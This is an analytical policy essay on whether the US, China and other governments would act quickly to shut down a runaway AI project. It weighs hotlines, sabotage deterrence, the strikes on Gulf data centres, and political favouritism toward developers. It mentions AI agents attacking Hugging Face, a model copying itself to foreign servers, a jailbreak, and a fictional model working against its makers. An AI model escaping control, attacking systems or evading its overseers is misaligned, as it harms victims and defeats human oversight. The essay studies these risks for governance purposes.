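The United States and China have agreed to much less than a joint shutdown. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement, a day later, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

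In the arithmetic above, a channel like this provides shared evidence. An American official who learned that a model had copied itself to servers in China could use it to tell someone in Beijing with the authority to act. Without a channel, the message could sit in a public inbox, as OpenAI's warning to Australia did for almost 36 hours.

But neither government has publicly promised to shut anything down when it receives a message, so the channel alone does not make either more willing to act. The recipient would also have to believe the message. If the United States warned that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its model, China would suspect a trick unless the warning came with evidence, because the United States is the country that most wants to slow that laboratory down. The evidence might also reveal how American spies had obtained it. A government reporting trouble at home would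 be telling its main rival that one of its own leading projects was very capable and out of control.

The United States and China's experience with military hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. A channel is most useful if the people at each end have already practised using it on minor incidents, and there have been many of those in 2026.

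### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will not trust one another. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try. They think roughly this situation already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to defend.

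The sabotage would come in steps. A rival would first spy, then covertly spoil training runs, for instance through an insider. It could then use hackers to openly attack a site's power or cooling, and the last step would be to bomb the data centre. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell one another what these steps are, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to be confident that nobody is rushing ahead.

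Critics have concentrated on whether a rival would know when to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on an event that nobody can miss, but Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, and that a saboteur cannot be sure of doing enough damage. Arnold (2025) similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that outsiders can watch chips and buildings, but an advance in methods may not change either.

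Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that threats to bomb data centres are credible. Bombing one in Ohio or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power based on a guess about what a model might become. A leader might reasonably decide to wait, and the other side might count on that.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can tolerate some blurring of red lines, as it has in other disputes, and that states can sharpen the lines by talking. They also argue that a project in which AI systems did all the research would be too big and too important to hide from a determined intelligence service. They ask what the critics would do instead, since they think an unrestrained race or a treaty with no threat behind it would be worse.

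The reply is fairly convincing on detection, since frontier projects employ thousands of people and rivals are bound to be spying on them. It is weaker on whether sabotage would work, especially against a runaway project. Ruining a training run or destroying a building does not remove copies of the weights at other sites, and a government that had lost control of a model might be trying to shut it down while a rival's hackers were breaking the systems it needed. Sabotage makes more sense as a way to slow a state that is deliberately racing, which is the problem Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out to solve.

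### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 give some idea of what bombing can do, but they are not a test of MAIM, because Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes and was not trying to stop an AI project.

Amazon says the first strikes, in early March, directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, and a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The strikes cut the power supply, and some of the water used to put out fires did further damage. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail separately. In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole cloud region offline. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahraini sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security.

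| Amazon region | What was lost for good | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Everything that customers had stored only there | Offline; Amazon promised an update in early 2027 |
| UAE, one of three zones | Everything that customers had stored only in that zone | Amazon is replacing damaged equipment |
| UAE, the other two zones | Nothing confirmed | Amazon is still trying to recover them |

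Amazon admitted the permanent data losses on 15 September, six months after the first strike, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements were designed to withstand. The outages disrupted some banks. But Amazon had told customers to move after the first Bahraini zone went down, and most had done so before the second went down, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

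A developer would be in the same position as the customers who moved. An attack on one region could destroy a model stored only there, but a developer with another copy elsewhere would lose computing power and keep the model. More than a month passed between the strikes that damaged the first Bahraini zone and the disruption that closed the region, so an attacker trying to destroy every copy would have to act much faster than Iran did.

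Bombing does disable a data centre for longer than a power cut. Before the war, building and connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average, according to Just Security. War also makes new sites more expensive. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing hardware, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, so the insurance would come to about $190 million a year.

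Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map showed the correct location, which was not publicly known. That supports the claim that a large AI site is hard to hide. A former Revolutionary Guard commander made another threat in October, according to Zanon.

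The UAE has reacted much as critics of MAIM would expect. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters the government is likely to replace most of the single 5 GW campus with a network of data centres around the country. It is considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, and protecting the sites with interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

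Such a network would be much harder for an enemy to destroy. The Emirati government could still order G42 to close it, but cutting off the electricity would mean disconnecting more than one campus, and the new designs are also likely to include more backup power and cooling. Foreign inspectors would have more sites to visit, some of them inside a mountain that also houses the army's data.

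## How governments treat their own leading AI developers

In a joint shutdown, the government of the developer's home country matters most, because it usually has the most chips on its territory and the most power over the company. In the earlier example of three host governments, the chance that all of them act within a week would fall from 51% to 26% if the home government were only 40% likely to act. The argument for expecting such a low figure has four premises:

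1. The state wants its own developers to lead the world in AI.
2. Its economy and armed forces depend on the developer.
3. People will disagree about the danger when officials have to decide.
4. The developer can lobby against action.

A frightening enough event could outweigh all these reasons to hesitate. The US government has also acted twice against Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, so the argument cannot hold for every leading developer, though it may still hold for some.

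### The race with China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, said they agreed. On 13 September President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The following day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

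Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

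The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Legislators might later turn its promises into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who found a runaway project would report to the company's board, and the published terms do not require anyone to tell the government.

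Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He seems to object to standing rules much more than to acting against a particular company.

The race with China can even give a government a reason to act against its own AI developers. Lutnick's June order was aimed partly at Chinese military intelligence. A government motivated by that race may quickly block foreigners' access to a model but be slow to stop one that is improving too fast at home.

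The United States also has several frontier developers, so it could close one for a month and still expect to lead. This would do little to reassure officials if the runaway project were far ahead of its American rivals, which is quite likely if its AI were improving itself.

### The turbines at Southaven

The gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. It alleged that dozens of the turbines lacked required permits and pollution controls, and asked the court to stop them until xAI complied and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration defends Musk’s xAI data centers in court* reports that xAI kept adding turbines, going from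 27 to 57 by mid-May.

On 15 June, three days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed by the Justice Department, argues that the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive branch, so a citizen suit can't continue over its objection. The motion relies on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called the continued operation of xAI's model, Grok, "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley said Grok had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the war with Iran, and warned that limits on xAI's energy supply or its reserve computing capacity would severely affect many of the Pentagon's tools.

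This is the best evidence for the second premise. The NAACP wanted a judge to shut off the turbines, which is roughly what officials might need to do in an emergency, and the government objected that the armed forces needed the computers. If officials later tried to shut off the turbines themselves, SpaceX's lawyers could cite Stanley's declaration against them.

The intervention was also unusual. In an analysis cited by Paddison (2026) in *Trump’s Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*, Erika Kranz of Harvard Law School called it the first time the government had joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue for dismissal. However, the case concerned air pollution, and officials who protected xAI from a permit dispute might not protect it from evidence that Grok was out of control.

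Stanley's declaration also contains evidence that the Pentagon could manage without xAI. He described Grok as one of four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suited to the Pentagon's classified networks. Losing xAI would therefore leave the Pentagon with two other suppliers for those networks. Its slow phase-out of Claude suggests that depending on a supplier delays a cut-off more than it prevents one.

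SpaceX may be harder to do without than Anthropic, because it also launches the government's satellites and astronauts. In June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies during a public quarrel with him. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the Southaven suit but could not dismiss it. Officials can block a citizen suit only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, and the Environmental Protection Agency has not brought one. Four days after the ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP asking Brown to declare that the government can dismiss the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case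 against xAI*.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the company had called its turbines "mobile sources", exempt from the rules for stationary ones. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that by 30 November the government was asking Brown for permission to appeal.

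A judge could therefore still stop the turbines against the president's wishes, but this would help little in an emergency because lawsuits are slow. The NAACP gave notice of its suit on 13 February and asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). In late October Brown had still not decided whether the turbines needed permits. The Clean Air Act also covers only the turbines' emissions, so nobody could use it to challenge what the chips are doing.

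### Believing a warning

Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference in Los Angeles and called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Huang, whose company would lose sales in a slowdown, has also dismissed AI risks as overblown. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the developers to slow down if they were scared and to stop pretending they needed permission. He thought they wanted protection from lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack and rules that would hold back newer rivals.

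Sacks also conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He had no way to check the warning, so he judged the motives of the people who gave it. Officials could discount almost any warning this way, since a rival may want the developer's customers and a former employee may have a grudge. Doubt about Amodei's forecast was reasonable because what he predicted had not happened, but the attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because it had a victim.

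Disagreement did not stop officials in June, though, when they acted against Anthropic over a jailbreak that many outside security experts thought minor. Unclear evidence leaves officials room to do what they already wanted, whether that is to act or to wait. The third premise therefore does not by itself favour inaction.

### Money, votes and investigations

Musk gave more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor and was spending heavily on the midterms, according to the Associated Press's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, the day of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and the Justice Department went to court in support of xAI the following Monday. xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, held senior posts in the White House and the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

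A department spokesman told reporters that the department uses its discretion "without favoritism for any individual or company". None of these facts shows that Musk asked for help. Trump had made AI and energy production priorities long before the suit, and his officials might have defended another developer's turbines too.

Lobbying can also lead a government to act. The June order followed calls to officials from Amazon's chief executive. The AI industry also funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

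Voters are more worried about AI than the president is. MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026), citing a news agency, reported an NBC News poll in which 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Giella that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would say they oppose safety, so a better question would ask whether they would accept losing a service they use, or risk falling behind China, to stop a dangerous project.

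The Democrats' victory in November makes inaction politically riskier for the administration, because committee chairs will be able to demand documents and hold hearings. It does less to make Trump act, because he can veto bills and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Until January 2029, he also remains in charge of the officials who would send an export letter or seize a site.

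Investigations of OpenAI had begun before the election. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Both investigations show that OpenAI is subject to government scrutiny, but they gather evidence about past events and do not stop any system from running.

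### Danger or quarrel

The administration treated three American developers very differently in 2026:

| Developer | What worried somebody | Relations with the administration | What federal officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A jailbreak of Fable that helped find software flaws | In court against the Pentagon | Ordered the models kept from all foreigners |
| OpenAI | Agents that broke into Hugging Face | Working under a new Pentagon contract | Issued no known order to stop; opened inquiries |
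| xAI | Turbines that allegedly lacked permits | Owned by a company run by Trump's biggest donor | Tried to end the lawsuit |

OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so if officials had responded only to danger, OpenAI should have received an order at least as strict as Anthropic's. Officials' existing quarrel with Anthropic seems to explain the difference better. In the Pentagon dispute, one court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, though another rejected a similar claim.

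Some evidence suggests that officials cared about the danger. In June, they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, although they had no known dispute with the company. OpenAI was already shutting down the models when its role in the Hugging Face attack became public, so the government had less left to order.

Whether a developer refused a request may explain these cases better than danger or an earlier quarrel. The June order and Hegseth's ban both came after Anthropic turned down a request. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch and is not known to have refused a request to stop. The earlier quarrel may well have made officials less patient with Anthropic in June. Three developers are too few to tell these explanations apart, and xAI's case concerned a different kind of danger.

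If any of these explanations other than danger alone is right, a developer the government favoured would probably get more time than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it got. Officials would call its chief executive, who might sincerely believe that the staff had the problem under control and ask for another week. With a runaway project, granting that week out of trust could be a critical delay. OpenAI needed nine days to shut down its research model even though it was trying to.

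A government's attitude toward a developer can also change quickly. Trump threatened Musk's contracts in 2025, and a year later his administration's lawyers were defending Musk's turbines. How fast a government acts against a dangerous project could therefore depend on whether its leader is on good terms with the developer's owner at the time.

### Beijing and its own champions

China has shown that it will hurt one of its own leading companies. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange halted the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

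As with Anthropic, it is hard to tell whether the government was responding to a real danger or to a quarrel. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Regulators had good reason to worry about that, but they halted the share sale ten days after the speech, and the Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally. Beijing left Ant's existing business running, and its payment app, Alipay, worked throughout.

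Beijing also regulates AI companies, but mostly for reasons other than preventing loss of control of a model. Since August 2023, developers have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a research model that escaped its developer's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Information, some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. These travel limits keep knowledge inside China but do not slow the research.

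The Chinese state also gives the industry a lot of help. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion). The next month Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Because China is trying to catch up with the United States, it has at least as strong a motive as Washington does to let a successful project continue.

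A Chinese developer has less protection than an American one once officials decide to act. It can't expect a judge to suspend the order within a month, as American judges did for Anthropic and the steel companies, and Ma had no public way to fight the decision on Ant. Beijing could probably close a domestic AI project faster than Washington could. It is less clear that officials would hear of an embarrassing problem in time, because managers who remember what happened to Ma have good reason to hide it and try to fix it themselves. There is no public case of Beijing stopping a developer because it had lost control of a model.

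### Exercises with a runaway AI

Nobody has yet had to order the shutdown of a runaway AI project, so researchers have tried to learn from games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, run over four years. Players act as governments and leading AI companies, deciding what to build and whom to cooperate with. The facilitators found that races between teams were destabilising, that companies' interests often conflicted with their governments', and that agreements between rivals were hard to keep. An unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are based on the facilitators' experience of running the game, and many players were not officials.

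RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise closer to the problem. Players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and had to respond to large cyberattacks that might be the work of a rogue AI. Much depended on who or what was responsible, because the right response to a rogue AI is different from the right response to China. In such a crisis the reluctance argument might hardly come up at first, since officials would not yet know that an American developer was involved. In the Hugging Face attack, too, the victim could not identify the source for several days.

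*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a fictional account of the next few years that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a committee of company executives and government officials learns that the leading American model may be working against its makers while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The committee votes six to four, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other. The vote is fictional, but it shows how Kokotajlo and colleagues think the race with China would influence people who had already seen the evidence against the model.

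None of these games tests whether officials treat a favoured developer more gently. An exercise could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of serving officials the same evidence of a runaway model and the same legal powers, and changing only the developer. One group would deal with a company that was suing the government, and the other with a company that supplied the government's weapons software and whose owner paid for the president's campaign. The organisers would record how many hours each group took to issue an order, and what it ordered.
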